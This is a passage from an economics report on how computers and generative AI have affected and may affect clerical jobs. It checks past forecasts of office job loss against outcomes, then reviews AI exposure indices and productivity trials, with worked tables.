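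The study also helps to explain why clerical work grew for so long. For most of the period, new technology mainly concerned manual work, and it increased the relative demand for occupations that required more education, paid better or employed more women, including clerical ones. Mental tasks became steadily more exposed to new technology from about the middle of the twentieth century. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, found the same contrast between the inventions of the 1880s and 1920s, which mostly concerned manual tasks, and those of the computer age. Clerical jobs therefore grew before 1980 partly because most inventions were for manual work, so that growth is poor evidence of how clerks fare when technology is aimed at their own tasks.

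Inventors have made little progress on work that involves dealing with other people. NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* reports that patents related to such work rose from almost none to only about 5 per cent of the total by 2010. This is consistent with the growth in the number of receptionists and bill collectors during the decades when the number of typists fell. The patent data can't show whether such work is safe from software that holds a conversation, because no such software was on sale at the time.

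Liu and colleagues then used a mathematical model to simulate the effects of AI, which predicted a reversal of the old pattern. Relative demand would fall for educated, well-paid and mostly female occupations over the next five to ten years. It would fall most for jobs that need an average amount of education, which include many clerical jobs. The prediction concerns shares of employment, so the total number of clerks would not necessarily fall. The historical analysis also has weaknesses. Patents record inventions, which offices may have adopted decades later or never, and a modern language model may lack precise information about what a clerk did in 1910.

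### One hundred hours

An invented example shows why past automation is weak evidence about what comes next. Suppose the clerks in one office once needed 100 hours a week to run the payroll. Over several decades, software took over 60 of those hours, including the arithmetic, the ledger entries and the printing. Clerks spend 20 of the remaining 40 hours settling disputes or taking responsibility for the result. They spend the other 20 reading emails and notes and turning them into figures. The only reason earlier software couldn't do this was that the information arrived as free text.

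The office now buys a tool that reads text reliably, and it removes those 20 hours. That is half of the work the clerks still had, but only 20 per cent of the original job and a third of what the earlier software removed.

The result depends entirely on how the remaining 40 hours divide, and the office's history is identical in every row of this table.

| Hours of judgment or responsibility | Hours of reading free text | Share of the original job removed | Share of today's job removed |
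|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 | 5% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 35 | 35% | 87.5% |

In each case, 60 hours of work were automated and 40 remained. Optimists assume that the first row describes the office and pessimists that the last row does, but neither can prove it from the fact that some work remained.

The tool might also save less time than estimated in the table. If checking its output takes a quarter of the time that reading used to take, the tool saves 15 hours instead of 20, and the work falls by 37.5 per cent instead of 50. If the clerk who settles disputes has to read half the messages herself to understand them, the tool saves 10 hours and the work falls by a quarter. This illustrates the bundling argument. More business could replace the lost work, but with half the work per payslip the office would need twice as many payslips, and a company doesn't hire more staff because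 its payroll has become cheaper to run.

Most ratings of AI exposure count tasks, but finding how a job is really divided requires measuring hours. By a widely used method, 44 per cent of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, mostly record-keeping and planning, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks take up only about 16 per cent of the working day. They estimated the time spent on nearly 18,000 tasks, using official surveys of how often workers do each one and a language model's judgments of which tasks take longer. Weighting by time changed 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations and moved the top of the list away from clerical work towards analytical jobs. The durations are still estimates, though the researchers checked some of them with workers. Even with accurate hours, only trials can establish whether AI can now do the tasks.

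A task's past survival helps predict its future if people kept the task for a reason that machines that read well don't remove, such as the need for someone to be liable or customers' insistence on a person. Work that is expensive to divide will probably also be slow to change. But if work survived only because no machine could read, its survival doesn't show whether it will outlast machines that can, however long it has lasted. The recent steadiness of secretaries' jobs is better evidence, since employers can now buy such machines. Even so, employers can be slow to cut jobs they don't need. Cabot Bank's managers left 120 unnecessary posts in place for years because they were busy with something else.

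## Past forecasts of office job loss, checked against what happened

Delays like Cabot Bank's are one reason forecasts of office job loss have so often been wrong. Most of these forecasts set a date that passed without the predicted losses. Economists who expected clerical jobs to keep growing were also wrong, and in the 1980s their errors were about as large.

### The forecasts

Riche (1982), in *Impact of new electronic technology*, recalled that when computers first entered offices, people often predicted that they would displace large numbers of clerks. Instead the number of clerks kept growing. According to Riche, this happened because the volume of clerical work grew faster than computers eliminated jobs, and because managers began to order reports that had previously cost too much to prepare.

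Riche did not name the forecasters. In a prominent 1960 forecast, Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote that machines would be technically able to do any human job in an organisation by 1985. He did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought people would move to the work in which machines had the smallest advantage. Paschell and Willis, in their 1958 careers guide, expected computers to displace only some kinds of clerk.

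The best-known European warning came from Simon Nora and Alain Minc, two French officials who reported to their president in 1978 on the computerisation of society. They thought computers could cut employment in banking and insurance by up to 30 per cent within ten years.

American researchers made several forecasts in the early 1980s, as word processors and personal computers spread. Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin modelled the whole economy, David Roessner studied clerks in banking and insurance, and Matthew Drennan extended past trends in six office industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also published its regular projections. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed much of this work in 1985 and concluded that the number of clerical jobs was highly likely to fall.

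In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. In 2019, the research firm Forrester forecast that automation would take 73 per cent of "cubicle" jobs by 2030.

| Forecaster | Date | Method | Claim | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters recalled by Riche | 1950s–60s | Not given | Computers will displace large numbers of clerks | Not given | Wrong direction: clerical jobs rose by over 80% from 1960 to 1980 |
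| Paschell and Willis | 1958 | Study of tasks in offices with computers | Machine operators and sorters at risk, secretaries and bill collectors safer | Not given | Mostly right up to 1980 |
| Simon | 1960 | Reasoning from early AI research | Machines able to do any job in an organisation | 1985 | Far too early |
| Nora and Minc | 1978 | Government inquiry | Up to 30% fewer jobs in French banking and insurance | Ten years | No fall of that size in banking by 1988 |
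| Drennan | 1983 | Extension of past trends | Clerks in six industries up 25–34%, but a smaller share of staff | 1978–1990 | Matches the later national pattern of rising numbers and a falling share |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1983 | Industry forecasts and staffing ratios | Clerks up 26.5% | 1982–1995 | Much too high |
| Leontief and Duchin | 1984 | Input-output model | Clerical share down from 17.8% to 11.4% | 1978–2000 | Right direction, far too early |
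| Roessner | 1984 | Expert panels and task analysis | Clerks down 25% in banking and 39% in insurance | 1980–2000 | Too early for bank tellers |
| Office of Technology Assessment | 1985 | Review and case studies | Absolute fall in clerical jobs | 2000 | Wrong by 2000, right afterwards |
| Hunt and Hunt | 1986 | Review of other forecasts | Clerical jobs will grow at or slightly below the average rate | About ten years | Jobs grew, but far more slowly than average |
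| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | Machine-learning ratings of 702 occupations | 47% of jobs at high risk | Perhaps a decade or two | Partial support so far |
| Forrester | 2019 | Analysts' forecast | 73% of cubicle jobs automated | 2030 | Far behind schedule in 2024 |

Roessner's figures come from his most likely scenario, as Hunt and Hunt report them. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes smaller falls from the same project, 10 per cent in banking and 22 per cent in insurance. Checking the forecast exactly would require job counts that use Roessner's 1980 definitions. But tellers made up nearly half of bank clerks in the late 1970s, and there were more tellers in 2010 than in 1982.

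### Leontief and Duchin's projection for 2000

Leontief and Duchin used an input-output model, a set of tables showing what each industry buys from the others and how much labour it needs per unit of output. They took the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts of demand for goods and services, then reduced the labour requirements to allow for computers.

The forecast assumed that word processing would affect all of a typist's working day and save 80 per cent of it, and that 70 per cent of typists would have the equipment by 1990. Together, these assumptions imply a 56 per cent cut in the typing labour needed for a given amount of output. For typists, stenographers and secretaries together, the forecast set the labour needed per unit of work in 2000 at 45 per cent of its 1977 level.

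In their scenario of rapid computerisation, the clerical share of employment fell from 17.8 per cent in 1978 to 11.4 per cent in 2000. The same scenario had 45 per cent fewer clerks in 2000, which sounds like a forecast that nearly half of them would lose their jobs. As the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, however, the comparison was with an imaginary 2000 in which automation had stopped in 1980. Total employment grew by 76 per cent in the scenario, so the number of clerks actually rose by about 13 per cent:

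1.76 × 11.4 ÷ 17.8 = 1.13

That much growth required more workers than the country was likely to have. Leontief and Duchin therefore ran another version with less demand, in which the number of clerks fell from 18.0 million in 1982 to 17.8 million in 1995.

The census series based on the 1950 list of occupations best matches Leontief and Duchin's definition of clerks, because both include cashiers. In that series, clerks made up 17.4 per cent of workers in 2000. But Leontief and Duchin left out public administration, which employed about a tenth of all clerks in 1982 and only about a twentieth of all workers. Excluding it lowers the census figures by roughly one percentage point.

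| Clerical share of employment | Start | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leontief and Duchin's projection | 17.8% (1978) | 11.4% |
| Census, all workers | 19.3% (1980) | 17.4% |
| Census, roughly adjusted to exclude public administration | 18.3% (1980) | 16.5% |

On the adjusted figures, Leontief and Duchin's projection for 2000 was about five points too low, or some six million clerks. The clerical share fell by less than two points, while they had projected a fall of more than six. In 2025 the share was 10.1 per cent without cashiers and would be roughly 12 per cent with them, so it reached the level projected for 2000 about 25 years late.

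Part of the error came from how Leontief and Duchin modelled work outside offices. They allowed no technical progress except from computers, so employment in occupations that computers barely affected had to grow in step with demand. Their model produced a 46 per cent rise in the number of farmers and farm workers between 1982 and 1995, which Hunt and Hunt say nobody really expected. These extra workers lowered the clerical share of total employment. If output per worker outside clerical work had grown by an additional 1 per cent a year from 1978, the model's non-clerical workforce in 2000 would have been about a fifth smaller, and the clerical share would have been 13.8 per cent instead of 11.4 per cent. This rough correction removes nearly half of the gap between the forecast and actual clerical shares.

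### Hunt and Hunt's objections

Hunt and Hunt thought the forecasts by Leontief and Duchin and by Roessner were much too pessimistic. They objected mainly that these forecasts assumed a revolution in office work that would not affect demand. If computers made banking much cheaper, customers would presumably use more of it, and banks would invent new services to sell.

Roessner's forecast for bank clerks depended heavily on how much their workload would grow. Roessner expected it to grow by 82 per cent between 1980 and 2000, while the time needed for each unit of work fell by 59 per cent. That would cut the number of clerks from 1.1 million to 824,000. If the workload had grown by 143 per cent, banks would have needed as many clerks as before. The objection is persuasive for banking, where clerks made up nearly two-thirds of the staff and their pay presumably had a real effect on prices, but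 it is much weaker for a factory's payroll office.

Hunt and Hunt also objected that the forecasters ignored the growing amount of paperwork behind each product. For example, a manager who knows that a letter can be corrected in minutes may ask for three more drafts. Leontief and Duchin had considered this, but assumed that any increase in drafts would be temporary and that good management could prevent it. Riche's account of the new reports suggests that the experience of the 1960s and 1970s supported Hunt and Hunt's objection.

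Their third objection was that the productivity figures were inflated. The fivefold gain for typists came from a short, unsigned article in a trade journal. Other studies that Leontief and Duchin cited found labour savings of 20 to 50 per cent, which would raise output per hour by 25 to 100 per cent, compared with 400 per cent in the forecast. The forecasters also made too little allowance for training, maintenance and breakdowns. And they applied the same savings to firms of every size, although an office with one secretary will probably keep her even if she types twice as fast.

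Roessner's forecast depended on technology that did not yet work well. His team expected optical scanning and voice recognition to be widespread by 1992, eliminating the keying of data and text, and expected software to be able to write software by 1998. Hunt and Hunt asked whether anyone would base policy on artificial intelligence, "a technology which has been kicking around research labs since the 1950s". They were right to doubt the dates. In 1999 Cabot Bank still needed people to key the amounts on many of its cheques. But the technology did arrive later. In early 2026 Spotify announced that its best developers had stopped writing code and were relying on AI instead.

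### "No persuasive evidence"

Hunt and Hunt found "no persuasive evidence" that clerical jobs would decline significantly. This was a reasonable judgment of the evidence available in 1986, and the number of clerks kept rising until about 2000. They also warned that nobody could forecast occupations more than ten years ahead, so it would be unfair to treat their conclusion as a forecast for 2025.

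But their own forecasts were too optimistic, even while clerical employment was growing. They predicted that it would grow about as fast as total employment or slightly slower. Between 1983 and 2002 it grew less than a third as fast, and then it fell.

The clearest error was Hunt and Hunt's forecast that the number of secretarial jobs would "definitely increase". The 1980 census counted more than four million secretaries, using an older definition. The total is now well below that, even including medical, legal and executive secretaries.

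Their advice to policymakers has held up worst. They called it "sheer folly" to shape policy around the chance that clerical jobs might decline. A woman who became a typist at 22 in 1986 was 36 in 2000, so most of her working life came after the growth had ended. Retraining every typist in 1986 would have been wasteful, but helping new typists learn another skill would have cost much less and wouldn't have required predicting exactly when the growth would end.

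The official projections were also too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of payroll clerks to rise from 201,200 in 1982 to 268,800 in 1995, but there were 161,100 in 2024. The bureau also expected computer operators to be the fastest-growing clerical occupation, growing 76 per cent by 1995. Computer operators have since almost disappeared, much as tabulating-machine operators did before them.

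The Office of Technology Assessment blamed the bureau's reliance on past staffing patterns, which the bureau's analysts adjusted by judgment. For accountants, the analysts assumed that no new technology would affect employment. Spreadsheets were already on sale, and they changed accountants' work a great deal, but the number of accountants still rose. The forecast was therefore right about the direction of employment even though it misjudged the technology.

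### Frey and Osborne's ratings after 2019

Frey and Osborne estimated which occupations could technically be automated. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged 70 occupations by hand, asking whether computers could do all the tasks. An algorithm then used official job descriptions to extend those judgments to 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was at least 70 per cent, and 47 per cent of US jobs were in such occupations. They did not predict how many jobs employers would cut, although newspapers often reported the 47 per cent as if they had.

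Other researchers asking similar questions produced estimates as low as 9 per cent. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence* attributes much of the difference to whether researchers assumed machines would automate whole occupations or only particular tasks.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, compared Frey and Osborne's ratings with employment from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in high-risk occupations and 6 per cent in moderate-risk occupations, while it grew by 8 per cent in low-risk ones. The ratings therefore separated the low-risk occupations from the rest but put the other two groups in the wrong order.

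The order of the three groups depends on a single high-risk occupation, fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131 per cent. This affects the result because the averages give every occupation equal weight, however few people work in it. Without fashion models, employment in the high-risk group also fell by about 6 per cent on average. Pay rose by 21 to 26 per cent in the three groups, but consumer prices rose by about 23 per cent over the same period, so most of the increase was inflation.

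The sample is also a strange choice for testing Frey and Osborne's forecasts. Broady and colleagues started from 80 occupations that Microsoft researchers had rated as the most or least suited to its AI assistant, Copilot, and matched 70 of them. The sample leaves out occupations rated in the middle, as well as bookkeepers, payroll clerks and secretaries, though it includes nine occupations from the official office and administrative support group.

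| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in jobs, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts clerks | 99% | −12% |
| Brokerage clerks | 98% | −16% |
| Telephone operators | 97% | −17% |
| Switchboard operators | 96% | −47% |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 84% | −33% |
| Statistical assistants | 66% | −40% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 61% | +3% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | −7% |
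| Emergency dispatchers | 49% | +6% |

The five high-risk occupations in this table lost an average of 25 per cent of their jobs, and the four moderate-risk ones lost about 10 per cent. The ratings therefore predicted job losses among clerks better than the overall averages suggest. But most of these occupations are small, and the only very large one, customer service representatives, shrank by only 7 per cent. The pandemic also disrupted employment during these years, and Broady and colleagues do not attribute the changes to automation.

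The same figures allow a rough test of Forrester's forecast. An occupation that lost 73 per cent of its jobs between 2019 and 2030 at a steady rate would shrink by about 11 per cent a year and would have lost 45 per cent by 2024. Of the nine occupations, only switchboard operators had lost that large a share. The forecast period has four years left, and losses could speed up. The forecast would also be easier to meet if "automated" meant only that software could do most of the work.

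### Direction, timing and feasibility

The forecasters who expected computers to reduce clerical employment in the 1960s got the direction wrong. They may have been right about how much labour a computer saved on a given payroll, but they assumed that the amount of office work would stay roughly the same, and it grew quickly enough to offset the labour saved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made the opposite mistake with computer operators, by assuming that an occupation created by a new machine would keep growing as the machines improved.

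Leontief and Duchin, Roessner and the Office of Technology Assessment mostly got the timing wrong. The decline they forecast did eventually come, but a forecast that is 25 years early is not much use to anyone choosing a career. The delay also changes who bears the loss, since attrition can absorb a slow decline. Even the original projection was fairly gradual. It had the share falling from 17.8 to 11.4 per cent over 22 years, or about 2 per cent a year, which is far below the rate at which tellers now leave their occupation.

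*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) warns against the remaining error, which is to treat what a machine could do as a count of the jobs that will be lost. Simon avoided this error in 1960 by keeping the two questions separate, but his forecast failed because he was wrong about the technology.

Frey and Osborne's ratings have also begun to fail because they underestimated what computers could do. They assumed that computers would struggle with creative and social tasks, so they gave writers a 4 per cent chance of automation and editors 6 per cent. Broady and colleagues review evidence that language models have since improved at both kinds of task, including a 2025 study in which several models averaged 82 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 per cent for people. The 47 per cent estimate left out most of what chatbots do well, which is a reason not to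 dismiss it as alarmist.

### Whether failed alarms are evidence about AI

Hunt and Hunt complained in 1986 that "the employment apocalypse is always just ahead". A long run of failed warnings is a good reason to doubt the next one, especially if it gives an exact percentage and a round year. But the four forecasts of the early 1980s are closer to one failure than to four, because they all concerned much the same equipment and several used similar assumptions about demand.

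Some of the reasons the warnings failed apply just as well to language models. Employers still have to pay for new systems, train people to use them and deal with mistakes, and a small firm may still need its only secretary. Other reasons have weakened. The warnings of the 1960s came to seem mistaken partly because offices employed more clerks per hundred workers in 1982 than in 1972, but the clerical share has since been falling for decades.

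One reason was specific to the computers of the time. Hunt and Hunt wrote that they were not ready for "the unstructured situations where humans excel". This was a sound argument against Roessner's dates, but it no longer applies once a machine can make sense of a confused email. The failed forecasts are therefore reasonable evidence that offices will change more slowly than the technology, but they are a poor guide to how much of a clerk's work will eventually remain.

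Pessimists can reply that the optimists' forecasts failed too. In their lower-demand scenario, Leontief and Duchin projected that clerical employment, excluding cashiers, would fall by 5 per cent between 1982 and 1995, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a 25 per cent rise. It actually rose by 11 per cent, and took until 2002 to do so. On this rough comparison, the pessimistic forecast was 16 percentage points too low and the official one 14 points too high. A forecaster in 2000 who had learned only to discount pessimistic forecasts would have expected clerical employment to keep growing, when it was in fact beginning a long decline.

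## Ratings and trials of generative AI on office tasks

Hunt and Hunt doubted in 1986 that computers could handle the unstructured part of office work, and for more than thirty years they were right. Researchers have studied whether generative AI can handle it in two ways. Some go through official lists of tasks and rate whether AI could do each one or speed it up. This method covers every occupation but relies on judgment. Others run trials in which workers use AI or AI does the work itself, and measure the results. Trials provide firmer evidence but cover far fewer tasks.

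### From a task list to a score

The most widely used ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors first released in 2023. For each task listed in O*NET, they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. People who knew the technology well and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 both answered the question. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) describes the scoring.

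| Label | Can AI halve the time? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No | 0 |
| E1 | Yes, with a general-purpose system alone | 1 |
| E2 | Yes, with extra software or access to company systems | 0.5 |
| E3 | Yes, if it can also interpret images | 0.5 |

An occupation's AI exposure is the weighted average of its task scores:

exposure = sum of (task's weight × task's score), with weights that add up to 1

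Eloundou and her co-authors gave core tasks more weight than supplemental ones. To illustrate the calculation, this example uses five of a payroll clerk's tasks, with equal weights and invented ratings.

| Task | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read emailed explanations of missing hours | E1 | 1 |
| Draft replies to employees | E1 | 1 |
| Post hours to the payroll system | E2 | 0.5 |
| File payroll tax returns | E2 | 0.5 |
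| Settle a dispute by telephone | E0 | 0 |

The average is 0.6 if tasks that need extra software count for half, 0.4 if they count for nothing, and 0.8 if they count in full. No data can show which weight is right, because the choice depends on how much credit to give for software that an employer has not yet installed.

Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer AI models rate all 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks in O*NET, and found that this weight mattered more than any disagreement about what AI can do. Their main index counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings when the weight was the usual 0.5, but more when it was zero. The choice matters especially for clerks, who do much of their work inside company systems.

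Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from abilities instead of tasks. They asked people recruited online whether ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, were related to abilities like written comprehension. An occupation's score is an average across abilities, weighted by how much the occupation relies on each. But a payroll clerk and a judge both need written comprehension, so software that reads well raises both scores, even though only the clerk's reading usually produces a number that someone can check.

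The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, published an index in 2025 that combines a survey of workers with AI predictions. It scores tasks from 0 to 1 and averages the scores for each occupation in the international classification. Typists average 0.65, higher than nearly all of the 427 occupations in the index, according to Singulariki's *Typists and Word Processing Operators*, a web page that republishes the scores. General secretaries score 0.58, which is 0.06 lower than in the ILO's 2023 version. The drop presumably comes from a change in method, since AI did not get worse at secretarial work in those two years.

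In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined several of these measures in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. The categories draw on three sets of ratings, including those of Eloundou and Felten, and two sets of scores based on how people use AI. The Bureau ranked all occupations within each source, then took each occupation's median rank across the three sets of ratings and its median rank across the two sets of usage scores. It used an algorithm to sort the occupations into four groups, from "low" to "very high".

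Because the method ranks occupations, "very high" means only that an occupation is more exposed than most others. Some occupations would still rank at the top if AI could do very little for anyone. The Bureau also warns that the three sets of ratings assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, and that all five sources treat the tasks in a job as independent. Much of the evidence behind its new categories therefore predates software that can carry out a whole office procedure.

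### How clerks rank

Several other indices, like the ILO's, place clerks at or near the top. Squicciarini, in a study for UNESCO, also found that AI had the greatest potential to change tasks in clerical support occupations. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, instead rated how easily AI could learn each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and software rewards the better attempts. This training works best when software can simulate the work with little computing power and check the result.

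The index gives a score of zero to tasks that require a body. It rates the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easy the result is to verify, and converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100. Data entry keyers rank first of 894 occupations, with 76.1. Payroll clerks rank third with 75.2, or an average rating of about 7.8 out of 10, and order clerks rank fourth. This index comes closest to measuring codifiable work, and it suggests that much of the work clerks kept after earlier automation is still codifiable. However, it measures how feasible it is to train AI to do the tasks, and developers may not find that training worth paying for.

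AI models produced most of the ratings, and the ratings are not very consistent. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a study that gave the Eloundou questions to three leading models. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 per cent of the labels, and the average exposure they assigned ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. A single model's labels can also vary. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers, and more than 20 per cent of the labels changed. When they supplied news reports and research abstracts about what AI could do, the same change altered fewer than 2 per cent.

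A model may give the same wrong answer each time because it is repeating an exaggeration from a news report. But clerks score highly across different questions, raters and task lists, so their place near the top is fairly secure. Exact figures, such as a claim that AI can do 58 per cent of a secretary's tasks, are less reliable.

### Scores based on conversations with AI

Another way to measure exposure is to look at what people already ask AI to do. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. A work activity raised an occupation's score only if it made up at least 0.05 per cent of use. An activity counted for more if the chatbot usually completed the task and could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and if the activity was important in that occupation.

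Information and record clerks, a group that includes customer service representatives, scored 0.33, the third-highest of more than 90 groups. Secretaries and financial clerks (such as bookkeepers and payroll clerks) both scored 0.24. Tomlinson and colleagues caution that the scores are more meaningful as comparisons between occupations than as absolute amounts, so 0.24 does not mean that AI can do 24 per cent of a secretary's work. They also note that models have improved dramatically since 2024.

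Chatbot users are not representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) show in *Who Uses AI?* how much this affects scores built from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 per cent of consumer conversations and 52 per cent of business use, but 3.4 per cent of American jobs. A published score that uses these data ranks statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries among the most exposed occupations.

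Yin and Ogut recalculated that score, replacing each occupation's share of conversations with its share of the workforce. Customer service representatives (up 145 places), office clerks (up 132) and cashiers moved to the top of the ranking, while statistical assistants fell 340 places. If a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund were allocated by the original ranking, 39 per cent of the money would go to occupations not classed as exposed in the new one.

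There is strong evidence that the original scores favour programmers. The new ranking is weaker evidence that clerical work is the most exposed, because the correction favours occupations that employ many people. If a score consisted only of shares of conversations, the correction would rank occupations by size. Cashiers spend much of their day handling goods and payments, so they probably rank near the top more because there are many of them than because AI can do their work.

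Usage scores have two further weaknesses. Anthropic's measure counts a task only if the 2023 ratings gave it at least 0.5, so, as Mouchel and colleagues point out, it misses any new uses of AI on tasks those ratings ruled out. Yin and Ogut note that conversations record people who work with AI. A clerk whose employer has automated her task has no reason to ask a chatbot about it, so usage scores can miss that automation.

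### Typewriters on the task list

All the O*NET-based scores depend on accurate task lists. O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks. One of the 13 core tasks is to "operate 10-key calculators, typewriters, and copy machines", which has an importance rating of 87 out of 100, compared with 82 for reconciling discrepancies in the records. Supplemental tasks include comparing computer printouts with journals that clerks keep by hand. O*NET's *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants, Except Legal, Medical, and Executive* still mentions fax machines.

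An exposure score can count tasks that older software took over long ago as tasks that AI is about to take over. Suppose a bookkeeper's list has ten equally important tasks. Accounting software already does four of them, such as adding columns and posting totals to the ledger. The bookkeeper still does the other six, and AI could do three of those. A rater who sees only the list may mark the four automated tasks as exposed too, since a language model with a spreadsheet can add columns. The score would then be 70 per cent, although AI could do only half of the bookkeeper's current work.

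The rated share is an average of old and current tasks. If s is the proportion of the list that is out of date, then:

rated exposure = s × exposure of old tasks + (1 − s) × exposure of current tasks

In the example, 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%. The error can also be in the opposite direction, because a rater may decide that a language model can't help someone operate a typewriter.

| Old tasks that the rater marks as exposed | Exposure according to the list | Exposure of the work still done |
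|---|---|---|
| All four | 70% | 50% |
| Two | 50% | 50% |
| None | 30% | 50% |

Ratings seem more likely to overstate AI's effect on clerks, because raters will usually judge that AI can handle the tasks with explicit rules that earlier software already took over.

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to rate 18,797 tasks in 124 economies, asking whether any available technology could take over a meaningful part of the work and, if so, which kind. In high-income countries, software that follows fixed rules was the main way to automate about a quarter of the exposed tasks, and AI played an important part in just over 70 per cent. Treating all exposed tasks as exposed to AI would therefore overstate AI's contribution by up to about two-fifths (100 ÷ 70 = 1.43). These figures cover all occupations, and the share that needs no AI may well be larger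 for clerks.

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) avoids some of this confusion by having a language model judge separately whether computers without AI could do each task unaided and whether AI could. These judgments still don't establish whether employers have already automated the task. When O*NET surveyed bookkeeping clerks, 21 per cent said their job was highly automated and 35 per cent said it was not automated at all. Some of those who reported no automation may not think of a spreadsheet as automation, but others probably work for small firms that never bought much software. At those firms, AI that is cheap and easy to set up could automate tasks that conventional software could have done years ago.

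O*NET updates its task lists slowly. The August 2026 release has new task ratings for 205 of the 912 occupations with data from workers or experts, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). An earlier release, 30.0, had them for only 78, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. A complete round would take more than four years at the faster pace and nearly twelve at the slower one. New ratings don't necessarily mean new descriptions, since workers can rate the importance of a task whose wording hasn't changed. Exposure scores add a further delay. The Bureau's 2026 categories include Felten's scores, which are based on O*NET data from 2020.

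In *Predicting AI job exposure*, Evans thinks better lists would not help much. He asks whether the method would have worked in the past. Accountants would have come near the top of any ranking of exposure to computers, yet their number kept growing. Few people rating exposure to smartphones in 2005 would have thought of taxi drivers. Evans also doubts that anyone can describe most jobs completely enough to be useful.

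The accounting example does less to undermine exposure scores for clerical work. A 1980 ranking of exposure to computers would have put both bookkeeping clerks and accountants near the top, and the number of bookkeeping clerks did fall. A forecaster could have used the ranking to identify work that was about to change, but not to tell which of the two occupations would grow.

### Time saved by people who use AI

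*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is the best-known study of AI in clerical work, but it is already out of date. It followed 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents still waiting. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. AI Native Landscape, a website that reviews AI research, puts the gain for novices at 34 per cent and notes that the assistant was from the GPT-3 generation, well before ChatGPT.

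If the number of customer queries had stayed the same, a 15 per cent gain in productivity would have let the company handle them with 13 per cent fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). But people still had to read every conversation, so the study can't show how many queries the software could have handled alone.

An early laboratory trial found a larger effect on writing. Participants with ChatGPT finished tasks in 40 per cent less time, and the quality of their work rose by 18 per cent, according to MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions that such trials often lack realism. Researchers choose a self-contained task that suits the tool, whereas a clerk's letter may depend on a missing file.

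Time savings over a whole working week are smaller. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Half the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft's Copilot assistant inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Those who received it spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Workers who used it in more than half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31 per cent of their email time. They also finished documents somewhat faster but spent as long in meetings as before.

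The assistant changed the tasks that workers could change on their own. A worker cannot shorten a meeting alone, and most colleagues had no access to the tool. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), gave a saving of only 12 minutes a week, apparently because it counted just the time spent reading email. It also found that nearly 40 per cent of those with access used the assistant regularly. That fits the later averages, since 40 per cent of 3.6 hours is about 1.4 hours.

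In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked official records to a survey of 25,000 workers in occupations thought to be exposed to AI, including accountants and office clerks. Fortune (2025) reports that the workers saved an average of 3 per cent of their time. This is compatible with the laboratory result, because someone who spends a tenth of the week writing and does it in 40 per cent less time saves 4 per cent of the week.

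*Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, draws on a survey of 277 accountants and records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55 per cent more clients a week and had shifted about 8.5 per cent of their time from data entry to other work, such as communicating with clients and checking quality. At many firms, that data entry would be a bookkeeping clerk's job. AI use was also associated with closing the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. However, accountants and firms chose whether to use AI, so the more productive ones may simply have adopted it first.

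All these studies used AI from 2024 or earlier, and in all of them the worker stayed in charge of the task, so they are poor evidence about software that does the task from start to finish.

### Agents that do the work themselves

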